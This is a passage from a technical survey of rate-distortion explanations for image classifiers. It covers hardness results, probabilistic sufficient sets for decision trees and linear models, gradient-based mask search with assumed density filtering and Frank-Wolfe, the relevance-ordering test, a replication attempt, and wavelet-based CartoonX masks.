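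By making $m$ large enough, Wäldchen and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a mask within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest, for any $\alpha > 0$. Keeping all $d$ features is always within a factor of $d$ of the smallest mask, so in general no efficient algorithm can guarantee much better than this trivial solution. The result holds even with a gap, so checking sets by sampling does not help.

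The construction works because keeping more features can make a mask worse. In the table, keeping the block for $a$ nearly guarantees the output, but adding the block for $b$ makes the formula false.

### Worst cases and trained networks

The theorem is a worst-case result, showing that no efficient algorithm succeeds for every classifier and every input as the number of features grows. It does not apply to a single trained network and photograph, for which the smallest mask may be easy to find. The classifiers in the proof contain a satisfiability problem and thousands of features that matter only when all of them are 1, and the proof gives no reason to think that trained image classifiers resemble them.

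Such cases are also difficult to exclude. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that neural networks with a fixed number of layers and bounded weights can represent the hard classifiers, so limiting depth or weights does not help. They conclude that a guarantee would have to depend on subtler properties of networks and inputs, related to the structure of the training data, and that researchers do not yet understand these properties well enough.

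In practice, one can estimate a mask's distortion by sampling but usually cannot tell whether a much smaller mask would do as well. The size of a mask found by a heuristic is therefore only an upper bound on $R(\epsilon)$. When two decisions receive masks of very different sizes, the difference may come from a poor search rather than from the classifier.

### Small masks for most inputs

*Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) avoids the hardness results by settling for a weaker guarantee. For all but a small share τ of inputs, its algorithm finds a mask that preserves the decision with probability at least 1 − ε. The bound on the mask's size depends on an average for the classifier, $C$, rather than on the smallest mask for the given input. $C$ is the size of the smallest mask that guarantees the output, averaged over all inputs. The mask's size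 and the running time are both polynomial in $C$, 1/ε and 1/τ, but the running time also depends on the number of features.

The algorithm uses a decision tree, which tests one feature at a time along a path to a leaf that gives the class. The features tested along the path are sufficient for the tree's output. A tree that imitates a complex classifier may be too large to build, so the algorithm computes only the path needed to explain one input. It then checks by sampling whether the features on that path preserve the classifier's own decision.

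The algorithm next fixes the feature that most lowers noise sensitivity, the probability that the output changes when each feature is redrawn at random with a small probability $p$. The anchors method instead adds the feature that most improves precision. Suppose a classifier checks whether two of its many features differ. As in the earlier example of two equal features, no single feature improves precision, so the anchors method may add all the irrelevant ones. With $p$ = 0.1, the noise sensitivity for this classifier is 0.095. Fixing one of the two relevant features lowers it to 0.05, while fixing an irrelevant one does not change it.

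The guarantee is too weak to be useful for real images. Tracing the exponents through the proof gives an upper bound on the mask size that grows as $C^6/(\varepsilon^{30}\tau^{27})$. With ε and τ both at 0.1, the bound is at least $10^{57}$ features, up to a constant factor. The algorithm may return far smaller masks, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

The theorem also assumes binary features and inputs drawn uniformly at random. An algorithm could succeed on 99% of such inputs and still fail on every natural image. Blanc and colleagues call these assumptions the main limitation of their work, but do not believe the assumptions are necessary. *The Query Complexity of Certification* (2022) considers a stricter problem. Given any input, the algorithm must return a set of features that guarantees the output, provided that every input has such a set of size at most $k$.

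### Decision trees

Restricting the type of classifier is another way to look for efficient algorithms. Decision trees are a natural candidate because people often regard them as easy to interpret and because it is easy to check a mask on them. If the kept features agree with the path to a leaf, a random completion reaches that leaf with probability $2^{-u}$, where $u$ is the number of replaced features on the path. Summing these probabilities over the leaves with the right class gives the exact survival probability.

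Finding the smallest δ-relevant set is hard even for decision trees, where checking a given set takes almost no time. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022) prove in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* that no polynomial-time algorithm can find it for any fixed δ above 0, including δ = 1, unless P = NP.

Arenas and colleagues also study subset-minimal sets, which pass the threshold but contain no smaller set that passes. At δ = 1, these are easy to find for decision trees by dropping features one at a time until no more can be dropped. When the user may choose any δ, they prove that finding such sets is also hard, as Izza and colleagues had conjectured. Their proof builds trees in which a mask's survival probability equals the expected share of a formula's clauses that a random completion satisfies. Dropping a feature can raise or lower this share, so dropping features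 one at a time can stop at a set that still contains a smaller passing set. They leave open whether the problem is still hard for a single fixed δ below 1.

*Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) shows that even approximate solutions are hard to find. Some trees have a very small set of features that preserves the decision with high probability. In other trees, every set that preserves it with even moderate probability includes almost all features. Under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can distinguish these two kinds of tree.

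Arenas and colleagues identify two kinds of tree for which the problem is easier. In the first, at most a fixed number $c$ of features appear both below any given node and elsewhere in the tree. An algorithm can then work upwards from the leaves, storing at each node the best survival probability for every mask size and every choice of which shared features to keep. Each node has at most $2^c$ choices of shared features, so the algorithm finds the smallest mask in polynomial time.

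The second kind is monotone trees, in which changing a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. If a δ-relevant set for such a tree is not subset-minimal, one can drop some single feature and keep the set δ-relevant. Dropping features one at a time therefore finds a subset-minimal set for any δ. Finding the smallest set is still hard, because the hardness proof for δ = 1 uses a monotone tree.

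For other trees, Arenas and colleagues translate the search into a satisfiability formula and pass it to a SAT solver, a program that often solves large formulas quickly even though the problem is hard in the worst case. They report that this works on practical instances.

### Linear models

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) shows that accepting a tiny chance of a changed decision can shrink a mask enormously, even for these models. Suppose a model has 1,000 binary features and outputs 1 if

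$$1000\,x_1+x_2+\dots+x_{1000}\ge 1250,$$

and every feature is 1 in the input. To guarantee the output, the mask must keep $x_1$ and 250 of the others. If it keeps only $x_1$, the output changes only if fewer than 250 of the remaining 999 coin flips come up 1, which has a probability of less than $10^{-50}$.

For linear models with fair coin flips, the search is also easy. Let $g_i$ be how much the actual value of feature $i$ supports the decision, compared with the opposite value. Suppose a mask keeps feature $j$ but not feature $i$, although $g_i$ is larger. If we exchange the two and use the same coin flip for whichever one is not kept, the exchange matters only when the flip gives the opposite value. The decision then loses support $g_j$ instead of the larger $g_i$. The exchange therefore never lowers the survival probability, so the best mask with $k$ features keeps the $k$ features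 with the largest $g_i$. This leaves at most $d+1$ masks to check by sampling.

The argument works because each feature's support does not depend on the other features. This independence fails in the classifier built from "exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true", where keeping the block for $a$ helps only if the mask omits the block for $b$.

Bassan and colleagues also define the counterpart of a δ-relevant set, a set of features whose replacement changes the prediction with a required probability. This is a probabilistic version of Fong and Vedaldi's deletion game.

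### A limit on what queries can reveal

The hardness results so far limit computation. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, derive a separate limit on the number of times one must run the classifier, which holds however much computing power is available. They study methods such as LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that, like LIME, fits a linear model to the outputs for randomly masked inputs. They assume that each output has the form

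$$Y=\sum_i z_i\phi_i+\text{noise},$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if the query keeps feature $i$ and 0 otherwise, and only $k$ of the $d$ weights $\phi_i$ differ from zero. The task is to find out which $k$ features these are.

If all sets of $k$ features are equally likely, identifying the right one takes $\log_2\binom{d}{k}$ bits. For 5 features out of 100, there are 75,287,520 possible sets, which means about 26.2 bits. If the noise is normally distributed and as strong as the signal, each query provides at most about 0.5 bits, so reliable identification takes at least 53 queries. For 5 features out of 1,000, the requirement rises to 42.9 bits and at least 86 queries. Karakaya and Ercetin prove that if identification requires more bits per query than the queries can provide, the probability of an error approaches 1 as the problem grows, whatever the method.

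The limit was tested on simulated data with 12 features, of which 2 mattered. A method that tried every pair of features began to succeed at about the predicted number of queries. The regression methods modelled on LIME and KernelSHAP needed more, so part of their unreliability comes from the methods themselves.

In a second experiment, Karakaya and Ercetin divided a photograph of an astronaut into more and more segments while keeping the number of queries at 300. A regression located the face well with few segments, but its accuracy collapsed as the number of segments approached 300. They attribute this to the information limit. However, the regression estimated a separate weight for every segment, and such a method usually fails once there are about as many weights as measurements. The collapse therefore does not show that a better method would have failed.

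The limit does not apply directly to rate-distortion explanations. It concerns finding one correct set of features in a linear model, whereas several masks may be sufficient for the same decision, and finding any one of them is enough. Methods that use the network's gradients also get far more than one number from each run.

Even for LIME and KernelSHAP, the figure of 53 queries depends on how one models the classifier's nonlinearity. A trained network usually gives the same output for the same input, so most of the "noise" is the difference between the network and the linear model. Karakaya and Ercetin treat this difference as normally distributed noise, which they describe as a worst case that gives a lower bound on the information per query. Real queries may therefore supply more information, so fewer than 53 could be enough.

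## Finding a mask in practice, and how the results were tested

Wäldchen and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a mask close to the smallest one, so the methods in use search for a good mask without that guarantee. They allow features to be partly kept and adjust the mask by gradient descent until the distortion stops falling. Researchers then test the resulting mask by experiment.

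### Masks with fractional entries

Each entry $s_i$ of a relaxed mask can take any value between 0 and 1. The obfuscation then mixes the original value $x_i$ of a feature with a random value $n_i$:

$$y_i=s_i\,x_i+(1-s_i)\,n_i.$$

At $s_i=1$ the feature keeps its value, at $s_i=0$ it is random, and at $s_i=0.5$ it lies halfway between the two. In the 2019 paper, Macdonald and colleagues look for the relaxed mask that solves

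$$\min_{s\in[0,1]^d}\; D(s)+\lambda\|s\|_1,\qquad \|s\|_1=\sum_i s_i.$$

For a mask of zeros and ones, the sum of the entries is the number of kept features, so this is the weighted sum of distortion and size from before. What the relaxation adds is a gradient:

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial s_i}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(\Phi(x)-\Phi(y)\bigr)\,(x_i-n_i)\,\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial y_i}(y)\Bigr].$$

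The derivative of the distortion with respect to a mask entry, ∂D/∂s_i, is strongly negative if moving that feature towards its original value also moves the score towards the original score. Macdonald and colleagues use projected gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts all mask entries in the direction that lowers the objective and moves any entry that leaves the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest bound. The penalty adds λ to each entry's derivative, so an entry grows only while ∂D/∂s_i is below −λ.

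A simple case shows how the entries depend on λ. Suppose the score is a sum of independent contributions from three features. Random replacement leaves the average of each contribution unchanged but gives it a variance of $a_i$. The distortion is then $\tfrac12\sum_i a_i(1-s_i)^2$, and the best relaxed mask has the entries $s_i=\max(0,\,1-\lambda/a_i)$. For variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, this gives:

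| λ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ | Best mask of zeros and ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.60 | keeps all three |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 | keeps {1, 2} |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | keeps {1} |

Keeping a whole feature lowers the distortion by $a_i/2$ and adds λ to the penalty, so it lowers the total when $a_i/2$ exceeds λ, which is exactly when $s_i$ exceeds 1/2. Rounding the relaxed mask therefore gives the best mask of zeros and ones in this case. The argument depends on each feature contributing separately, which is rarely true of a neural network.

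### Estimating the distortion by sampling

The distortion is an average over random inputs that nobody can compute exactly for a deep network. The simplest way to estimate it is to draw random inputs, run the network on each and average the results. If the score lies between 0 and 1, the standard error is at most 0.031 with 64 draws and 0.011 with 512.

Macdonald and colleagues warn that sampling may be infeasible, depending on the number of features and the reference distribution. Checking a single mask takes little computation however many features there are, but a search repeats the draws at every step. With 64 draws per step, 2,000 steps require 128,000 runs of the network, along with their gradients. Rougher estimates are often enough for a search, however. Schulz and colleagues used only ten noisy copies of the image per step for their bottleneck masks.

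### Passing a mean and a variance through the network

The 2019 paper instead uses assumed density filtering (ADF), which replaces the random draws with one calculation. ADF treats the inputs to each layer as normally distributed and tracks only their means and variances. At the input, feature $i$ has mean $s_ix_i+(1-s_i)\mathbb{E}[n_i]$ and variance $(1-s_i)^2\,\mathrm{Var}[n_i]$, so a mask entry of $s_i=0.5$ removes three quarters of the variance.

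Each layer first multiplies its inputs by weights and adds constants called biases. If the inputs have mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, the results have mean $W\mu+b$ and covariance $W\Sigma W^{\top}$. This step is exact. The layer then applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. For a normal input with mean μ and standard deviation τ, let $\eta=\mu/\tau$, and let $f$ and $F$ be the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. After the ReLU, the mean and variance are

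$$m=\tau f(\eta)+\mu F(\eta),\qquad v=\mu\tau f(\eta)+(\tau^2+\mu^2)F(\eta)-m^2.$$

For a standard normal input, μ is 0 and τ is 1, so $f(0)=0.399$ and $F(0)=0.5$. The mean after the ReLU is 0.399, and the variance is 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341. Setting the negative half of the values to zero raises the mean from 0 and lowers the variance from 1.

The result is no longer normally distributed, since half of its values are exactly zero. But ADF passes on a normal distribution with the same mean and variance, which introduces an error. Suppose the next layer leaves the value unchanged and applies another ReLU. No values are negative, so the true mean stays at 0.399. ADF assumes a normal distribution that extends below zero, so it sets the negative values to zero again and gets a mean of 0.485.

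The 2019 paper uses the symbol σ with two meanings, which matters to anyone programming these rules. It defines σ as the diagonal of the covariance matrix, which consists of variances, and uses it that way in the rule for weights. In the rules for the ReLU, σ has to be a standard deviation. Both are 1 in the example above, but for an input with mean 0 and variance 4, the correct mean after the ReLU is 0.80, while inserting the variance gives 1.60. This is a slip in notation and does not show that the experiments used the wrong values.

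At the output, ADF has an estimated mean and variance of the score, which are all that the two-part formula for the distortion requires.

### Two ways to handle correlations

Tracking every covariance is impractical for large networks. A photograph with 150,528 features has a covariance matrix of about 23 billion entries. The diagonal variant of the method drops the covariances and treats the activations within a layer as uncorrelated. Suppose two neurons always have the same value, with a variance of 0.341. Their difference is always zero, so its variance should be zero, but the diagonal variant computes 0.68. It also computes 0.68 for the variance of their sum, which should be 1.36.

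The low-rank variant approximates the input covariance as $QQ^{\top}$, where $Q$ has 30 columns in the experiments, or about 4.5 million entries for a photograph. It passes $Q$ through the layers and multiplies each row by $F(\eta)$ at a ReLU. This keeps the main correlations but approximates the ReLU more crudely. For a standard normal input, it gives an output variance of 0.25 instead of 0.341. For the two equal neurons, it correctly gives the difference zero variance and gives the sum a variance of 1.

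ADF also needs a rule for every kind of layer. Average pooling, which replaces a small patch of activations with its mean, needs no new rule because it is a weighted sum, but max pooling, which keeps the largest activation, would need one. For the 2019 experiments on photographs, Macdonald and colleagues replaced the max pooling in a VGG-16 network with average pooling and retrained it. Sampling works with any network whose gradients one can compute, including those with max pooling.

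### What a relaxed mask can hide

A relaxed mask can preserve the prediction and have a small sum without selecting any features. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by 0.01 multiplies every class score before the softmax by 0.01, so the highest score stays the highest. If zero replaces the missing features, a mask with the value 0.01 everywhere therefore leaves the predicted class unchanged. For an image with 784 pixels, the entries of this mask add up to 7.84, about the same as for a mask that keeps eight pixels and removes the rest. However, the network still receives the whole image, at a hundredth of its contrast.

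Measures of agreement between predicted classes do not detect this problem. The squared distortion does, because a score that falls from 10 to 0.1 contributes a distortion of 49. Biases weaken the effect because they do not shrink with the input, and random noise weakens it because it would drown out an image at 1% strength. But with a zero filler and a measure based on the predicted class, a small total is not evidence of a small set of features.

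Rounding gives a definite set, but the set may behave differently from the relaxed mask. Rounding the mask of 0.01 at 1/2 leaves an empty set. With less extreme masks, the result can depend heavily on the threshold, as in Chang and colleagues' inpainting experiments. One therefore has to estimate the distortion of the set shown to a user with fresh random draws, rather than rely on the distortion of the relaxed mask.

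The search can also end at a poor mask. One example is a network with one ReLU, $\Phi(x)=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1)$, at the input (1, 1), where the score is 1. Zero replaces missing features, and λ is 0.1. The empty mask has a distortion of 0.5 and the full mask has a penalty of 0.2, so keeping both features is better. If the search starts with both entries at 0.2, the sum $x_1+x_2-1$ is negative and the ReLU outputs zero. Small changes to the entries don't change this output, so the gradient of the distortion is zero and the penalty alone drives both entries to zero. If the search starts at 0.6 instead, it raises both entries to 0.95, where the objective is 0.195.

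The 2019 experiments started every entry of the mask at 0.2 and used random replacement values. Random values make this failure less likely, because some draws switch the neuron on and so produce a gradient, but they do not rule it out. Gradient descent reaches a stationary point, where small changes bring no improvement, and a much better mask may exist elsewhere.

### Fixing the size with Frank-Wolfe

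In the Frank-Wolfe paper, Macdonald and colleagues replace the weighted sum with the size-limited form of the problem:

$$\min_{s}\;D(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|s\|_1\le k,\; s\in[0,1]^d.$$

They solve this with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a method from 1956 for optimising over a convex region. Each step has three parts:

1. Compute the gradient of the distortion at the current mask $s$.
2. Form the mask $v$ that keeps the $k$ features with the most negative gradients. If fewer than $k$ gradients are negative, $v$ keeps only those features.
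3. Move part of the way towards it, from $s$ to $s+\eta(v-s)$, with a step size η between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose there are four features, $k$ is 2, every mask entry is 0.5, and the gradients are −0.5, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.4. The target $v$ keeps the first and fourth features. With η = 0.5, the new mask is (0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.75), whose entries still add up to 2. No step can break the size limit, because any point between two permitted masks is also permitted.

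In step $t$, the algorithm starts with a step size of about $1/\sqrt{t+1}$ and halves it until the distortion falls. The search ends after 2,000 steps, or once moving towards any permitted mask would bring almost no further gain, judging by the gradient. In practice far fewer steps were enough. For an image of a handwritten digit, the masks after 50 steps looked the same as those after 200. Macdonald and colleagues say that masks of this quality take seconds to compute. Methods that need only one backward pass through the network are faster.

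Frank-Wolfe saves little time on this problem, although it is usually chosen to avoid projection, which moves a point outside the permitted region back to the nearest point inside. Choosing the target mask takes time of order $n\log k$ for $n$ features, while the best known projection for this region takes time of order $n$. Any advantage over projected gradient descent would therefore have to come from the masks Frank-Wolfe finds.

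The size limit controls the sum of the mask's entries, although Macdonald and colleagues write that it gives precise control over the number of relevant features. Suppose 100 features contribute independently and equally to the variance of the score, as in the table above, and $k$ is 5. The relaxed mask with the least distortion has the value 0.05 everywhere, and its distortion is 5% lower than that of any mask that keeps five whole features. This mask meets the size limit exactly but doesn't single out any feature. The published masks for images are much more concentrated because features of a real image differ in how much they matter, but the size limit alone does not ensure this.

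It can also be hard to notice that Frank-Wolfe is stuck. In the network with one ReLU, the gradient of the distortion at (0.2, 0.2) is zero, so the algorithm would calculate no gain from any step and meet its convergence test.

### From one mask to an ordering

Since a mask that suits one size may do badly at others, the Frank-Wolfe paper introduces a multi-rate variant, which solves the problem separately for a list of sizes and averages the masks. A feature that appears in most of the masks gets a high average and comes early in the resulting order. For photographs, the variant runs 15 searches, one for each of 15 sizes between 2,000 and 50,000. The average is useful only for ordering the features and is not an optimal mask for any of the 15 sizes.

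One can also optimise the order directly. Let $S_k$ be the first $k$ features of an ordering. The ordering variant minimises the average distortion over all sizes,

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}D(S_k).$$

The three-feature classifier at (1, 1, 1) has distortions of 1/8 for {1}, 3/8 for {3}, 1/4 for {1, 3} and 0 for {1, 2}. The average distortion is therefore 1/16 for the order $x_1,x_2,x_3$ and 5/16 for the order $x_3,x_1,x_2$.

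There are $n!$ ways to order $n$ features, so this problem needs a relaxation as well. An $n$ by $n$ table can represent an order by marking which feature takes which position. The relaxed version allows fractional marks, as long as every row and column adds up to 1. Each Frank-Wolfe step then finds the best assignment of features to positions without fractional marks, for which the standard algorithm takes time of order $n^3$. To reduce the computation needed for the gradient, Macdonald and colleagues evaluate the distortion at 40 randomly chosen sizes in each step instead of at all of them.

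The digit images have 784 features, so $n^3$ is about 480 million and the table has about 615,000 entries. The photographs have 150,528 features, so $n^3$ is about $3.4\times10^{15}$ and the table has 23 billion entries. Macdonald and colleagues therefore ran the ordering variant only on the digits. Storing the table as a mixture of a few whole orderings would save memory, but they point out that the gradients would still fill a complete table.

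### The relevance-ordering test

Explanation methods produce scores on different scales, some of them negative, so one cannot compare the numbers directly. The relevance-ordering test uses only the order of the features. It adapts the pixel-flipping test, an earlier way of comparing explanations, and proceeds as follows:

1. Sort the features by their relevance scores, breaking ties at random.
2. Start with a completely random input.
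3. Restore the original values, beginning with the most relevant features, and record the classifier's score along the way.
4. Repeat this with many random inputs and average the squared change from the original score.

The result is a curve of distortion against the share of restored features, which falls quickly if the order is good. Macdonald therefore describes a relevance map as a greedy strategy for computing the rate-distortion function. Apart from sampling error, the curve cannot lie below the true function $R(\epsilon)$, because each point comes from a particular set of features, and the best set of that size is at least as good. Even the best possible order may give a curve well above $R(\epsilon)$, because each set must contain the previous one, and the best set of 100 features need not contain the best set of 50.

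Random tie-breaking affects methods that produce sparse maps. Suppose a map scores 5,000 features above zero and all the others at zero. The test restores those 5,000 first and then the others in random order, so the curve past that point provides almost no information about the method.

### Results on digits and photographs

Both papers used the same two networks. One classifies images from MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, and has a test accuracy of 99%. The other is the modified VGG-16, retrained on STL-10, a collection of colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, and has a test accuracy of 93.5%. Each colour value counts as a feature, so a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features. The heatmaps show the average over each pixel's three colours.

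The 2019 paper compared its method with seven others: two that pass relevance backwards through the layers (Layer-wise Relevance Propagation and Deep Taylor), three based on gradients (sensitivity analysis, SmoothGrad and Guided Backprop), and SHAP and LIME. The test used 50 images from each collection, five per class, with 512 random inputs per digit and 64 per photograph. The reference values for the masks came from Gaussian distributions fitted to the training data.

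On MNIST, the distortion fell fastest for the rate-distortion masks. For a handwritten six, both the diagonal and the low-rank variant highlighted an area at the top that distinguishes it from a zero or an eight. On STL-10, the two variants differed more, and the low-rank variant picked out finer details, such as those in a dog's face. The distortion again fell fastest for the rate-distortion masks when few features were restored, but other methods reached lower distortion at some larger set sizes. Macdonald and colleagues explain that their method produces sparse maps and is not designed for large sets. Ordering the features with a score of zero at random would also raise its distortion at those sizes.

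The Frank-Wolfe paper repeated the comparison with the new variants and also measured how often the restored images received the right class.

| | MNIST | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Best variant in the test | ordering | multi-rate |
| Frank-Wolfe against projected gradient descent | slightly better | better up to 40% of features restored, similar beyond |
| Multi-rate against the 2019 method | little difference | better at every size |
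| 2019 masks are most similar to masks with | $k$ = 100 | $k$ = 2,000 |

All rate-distortion variants did better than the seven other methods on the digits. On the photographs, their lead was clearest when few features had been restored. Their curves did not fall steadily between 30% and 70% of features restored. Macdonald and colleagues attribute this to the largest size in the multi-rate list, 50,000, which is only a third of all features.

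Larger masks mostly extended the smaller ones. For a photograph of a monkey, the smallest masks covered parts of the face and body, and larger ones added more of the body and the tail. This is reassuring because, in the worst case, the best masks for two nearby sizes can have no feature in common. However, a local search found these masks, and the best masks may not be nested in the same way.

The comparison is limited by its small sample of fifty images. Tuning the 2019 method on one image per collection may have missed better settings, though it is unlikely to have fitted them to the test images. Averages can also hide how much a single explanation depends on such choices. In *SAM The Sensitivity of Attribution Methods to Hyperparameters*, Bansal (2020) found that explanations of image classifiers can change when only the random seed changes, and that average accuracy scores over a data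 set do not reveal this. To explain one decision, a user would have to repeat the search with several values of λ or $k$ and see which features remain.

Enlarging the STL-10 photographs from 96 by 96 pixels to 224 by 224 also inflates the feature count, from 27,648 colour values to more than five times as many. A mask of 2,000 features in the enlarged image therefore covers the same area as fewer than 400 colour values in the original.

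### An independent attempt to repeat the results

In a 2023 bachelor's thesis at the University of Münster, *Rate-Distortion System zur Erklärung von Entscheidungen von neuronalen Netzwerken*, Segeroth tried to reproduce the 2019 experiments but did not fully succeed. The rate-distortion masks had clearly higher distortion than in the original paper and no clear advantage over the other methods.

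Segeroth's attempt differed from the original experiments in both its networks and its settings. Segeroth did not have the original networks and trained new ones. The new MNIST network reached the same 99% accuracy as the original, so the discrepancy in the MNIST results is more informative than the one for STL-10. The STL-10 network reached 99% on training images but only 73% on test images, which suggests that it had partly memorised the training images. It also took images of 96 by 96 pixels instead of 224 by 224. Segeroth tried values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 for λ, all above the 0.05 that the 2019 paper used for photographs. The masks started at 0.25, the value in the published code, instead of the 0.2 given in the paper.

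Any of these differences could explain the weaker results. The bachelor's thesis suggests that the advantage depends on the network and the settings, but it cannot refute the original findings with one set of retrained networks. The later comparison in the Frank-Wolfe paper does not test this dependence, because it used the original networks and took the results for the other methods from the 2019 study.

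Segeroth also applied the method to text. Using 66,173 examinations from the University Hospital Basel, a small network chose one of 30 chest scan protocols from the words in a doctor's request. It chose correctly in 73% of the validation cases. The masks marked words such as "angiography" and "pulmonary embolism". For one protocol they also marked the absence of "tumour", "dissection" and "cough". A mask can mark an absent word because each word in the vocabulary is a feature that records whether the word occurs, and keeping a word absent can matter as much to the decision as keeping one present. In the relevance-ordering test on these requests, the method was again about as good as the others.

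### Does the test favour the method?

The height of the test curve at size $k$ is the distortion from keeping the first $k$ features. The size-constrained method minimises a relaxed version of this distortion, and the ordering variant minimises its average over the whole curve. The Frank-Wolfe paper presents its variants as different ways of optimising the curve. SHAP was not designed to find small sufficient sets, so its weaker result in the test does not show that its shares of credit are wrong.

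The test still provides evidence that the approximations work well enough on these two networks. The search uses fractional mask entries and ADF's approximation of the distortion, whereas the test restores whole features and runs the network on random inputs. If ADF's estimate were far off, or if the relaxed masks spread their weight as in the example with 100 equal features, the curves would show it. Someone who accepts low distortion as the definition of relevance can also regard the test as the right way to compare methods. The strongest competitors would then be other searches for small sufficient sets, such as the extremal-perturbation method or a greedy search, but neither paper includes them.

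The relevance-ordering test cannot establish whether low distortion is a good definition of relevance. Its results also depend on the choice of replacement values. A method that optimises its masks for Gaussian noise has an advantage if the test uses the same noise, and Picard and colleagues found that changing the replacement values in a similar test substantially changed the ranking of methods. Testing with replacement values that no method had used in its search would remove this advantage.

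A check against a known answer avoids the circularity. In a workshop paper of 2020, Macdonald wrote a logical function whose prime implicants are known as a neural network, and examined which explanation methods highlight them. The standard here comes from logic and does not depend on anyone's distortion curve. The three-feature classifier shows how such a check works. The network

$$\Phi(x)=1-\max\bigl(0,\;x_3-\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1)\bigr)$$

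gives the right output for all eight inputs. At (1, 1, 0), the prime implicants are {$x_3$} and {$x_1$, $x_2$}, so a method passes if its highest-scored features form one of these sets. The outer maximum is zero at this input and stays zero under small changes, so sensitivity analysis gives all three features a score of zero and fails. With fair coin flips as replacement values, the smallest mask with no distortion keeps only $x_3$ and passes.

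Even this check is not entirely neutral between definitions, because a rate-distortion explanation with an accepted error may be smaller than a prime implicant. At (1, 1, 1), the only prime implicant is {$x_1$, $x_2$}, but with an accepted distortion of 1/8, the explanation keeps only one of the two features. It would fail the check even though it meets its own definition. The check also requires listing the prime implicants, which is possible for a function that someone wrote down but not for a network trained on photographs, where a single image can have more than 100,000 features and nobody knows the right answer.

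## Masks over wavelets, shearlets and other representations

When a search selects individual pixels, the mask for a photograph tends to look like scattered dots. The size penalty is the same for ten adjacent pixels as for ten scattered ones, but a pixel next to a kept one usually has nearly the same colour, so keeping it too barely lowers the distortion. The dots can also form patterns that raise the class score by themselves, even though these patterns aren't visible in the photograph.

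The usual remedy is a smooth mask. Fong and Vedaldi optimised a coarse mask, enlarged it to the size of the image and penalised its total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring mask entries. Ten isolated pixels have a total variation of 40, because each differs from four neighbours, while a block of two by five pixels has only 14. A smooth mask shows roughly where the evidence lies, but it cannot follow fine lines. If a child sits behind the strings of a harp, a smooth mask that keeps the strings also keeps the child. Even a sharp pixel mask cannot keep the shade of a surface and remove its texture, because every pixel contains both.

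### Masking a transformed input

Kolek and colleagues therefore let the mask act on a different description of the input. They write the input as $x=f(h_1,\dots,h_k)$, where the $h_i$ are coefficients, such as the strengths of the frequencies in a sound, and $f$ rebuilds the input from them. With random values $v$ for the coefficients, the search becomes

$$\min_{s\in[0,1]^k}\ \mathbb{E}_v\Bigl[d\bigl(\Phi(x),\,\Phi(f(s\odot h+(1-s)\odot v))\bigr)\Bigr]+\lambda\|s\|_1,$$

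where $d$ measures the distance between two outputs. To evaluate a mask, one transforms the input, replaces the unkept coefficients with noise, transforms the result back and runs the classifier on it. If $f$ leaves its argument unchanged, this is the earlier method for pixels.

A suitable representation can make an explanation much shorter. *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* gives the example of a classifier of points in a plane whose output depends only on a point's direction from the origin. The mask generally has to keep both Cartesian coordinates, but in polar coordinates it only has to keep the angle.

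The size of a mask therefore means little unless we know the representation. In the extreme case, one could choose a representation whose first coefficient is the classifier's own score. A mask that keeps only that coefficient would preserve every decision without explaining any of them. The reader must be able to interpret the coefficients, and the objective does not ensure this.

The experiments of Heiß and colleagues on instrument sounds and radio maps, described earlier, fit this scheme. Kolek and colleagues list the sound results for all ten instruments. The importance of phase was at least 0.999 for eight instruments, and the importance of magnitude was above 0.8 for five.

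For the radio maps, each feature is a whole building or a single measurement. There are few enough features to build the mask greedily, adding at each step the one that lowers the distortion most. Kolek and colleagues also used the idea in training. When the city map lacks a building, they want the network to infer it from weak signals in its shadow and not from the surrounding streets, so they add a penalty to the training loss. The penalty is the squared change in the prediction at the missing building when all buildings are removed from the input. They show the effect on an example map, which does not establish how well it works in general.

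### CartoonX

In an image, a wavelet coefficient measures how strongly the brightness changes horizontally, vertically or diagonally within a patch of a particular size and position. It is close to zero when the patch is uniform and large when an edge crosses it. A few other coefficients measure the average brightness of large patches.

A row of four pixels with the values 9, 7, 3 and 5 illustrates the simplest wavelet, the Haar wavelet. The average of the row is 6, and the average of its left half is 2 higher. The first pixel is 1 above the average of the left half, and the third pixel is 1 below the average of the right half. The coefficients 6, 2, 1 and −1 therefore describe the row completely. Setting the last two to zero gives 8, 8, 4 and 4, which keeps the edge in the middle and removes the fine variation. A pixel mask that keeps two pixels would leave the other two unknown.

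Images that consist of smooth areas separated by edges need few large wavelet coefficients. Mathematicians call them cartoon-like, hence the name CartoonX for the method in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*. It works as follows:

1. Compute the wavelet coefficients of the image at five scales, and give each position in the transform one mask entry, shared by the three colours. Set all entries to 1.
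2. Draw 64 sets of random coefficients from normal distributions. At each scale, the mean and standard deviation are those of the image's own coefficients.
3. Mix the original and random coefficients according to the mask, transform the results back into images, and clip the pixel values to the permitted range.
4. Run the classifier on these images, average the distortion and add λ times the sum of the mask entries.
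5. Change the mask by a gradient step, clip its entries to between 0 and 1, and return to step 2, for 2,000 steps in all.
6. Multiply the final mask by the coefficients of a greyscale version of the image, and transform the product back into a picture.

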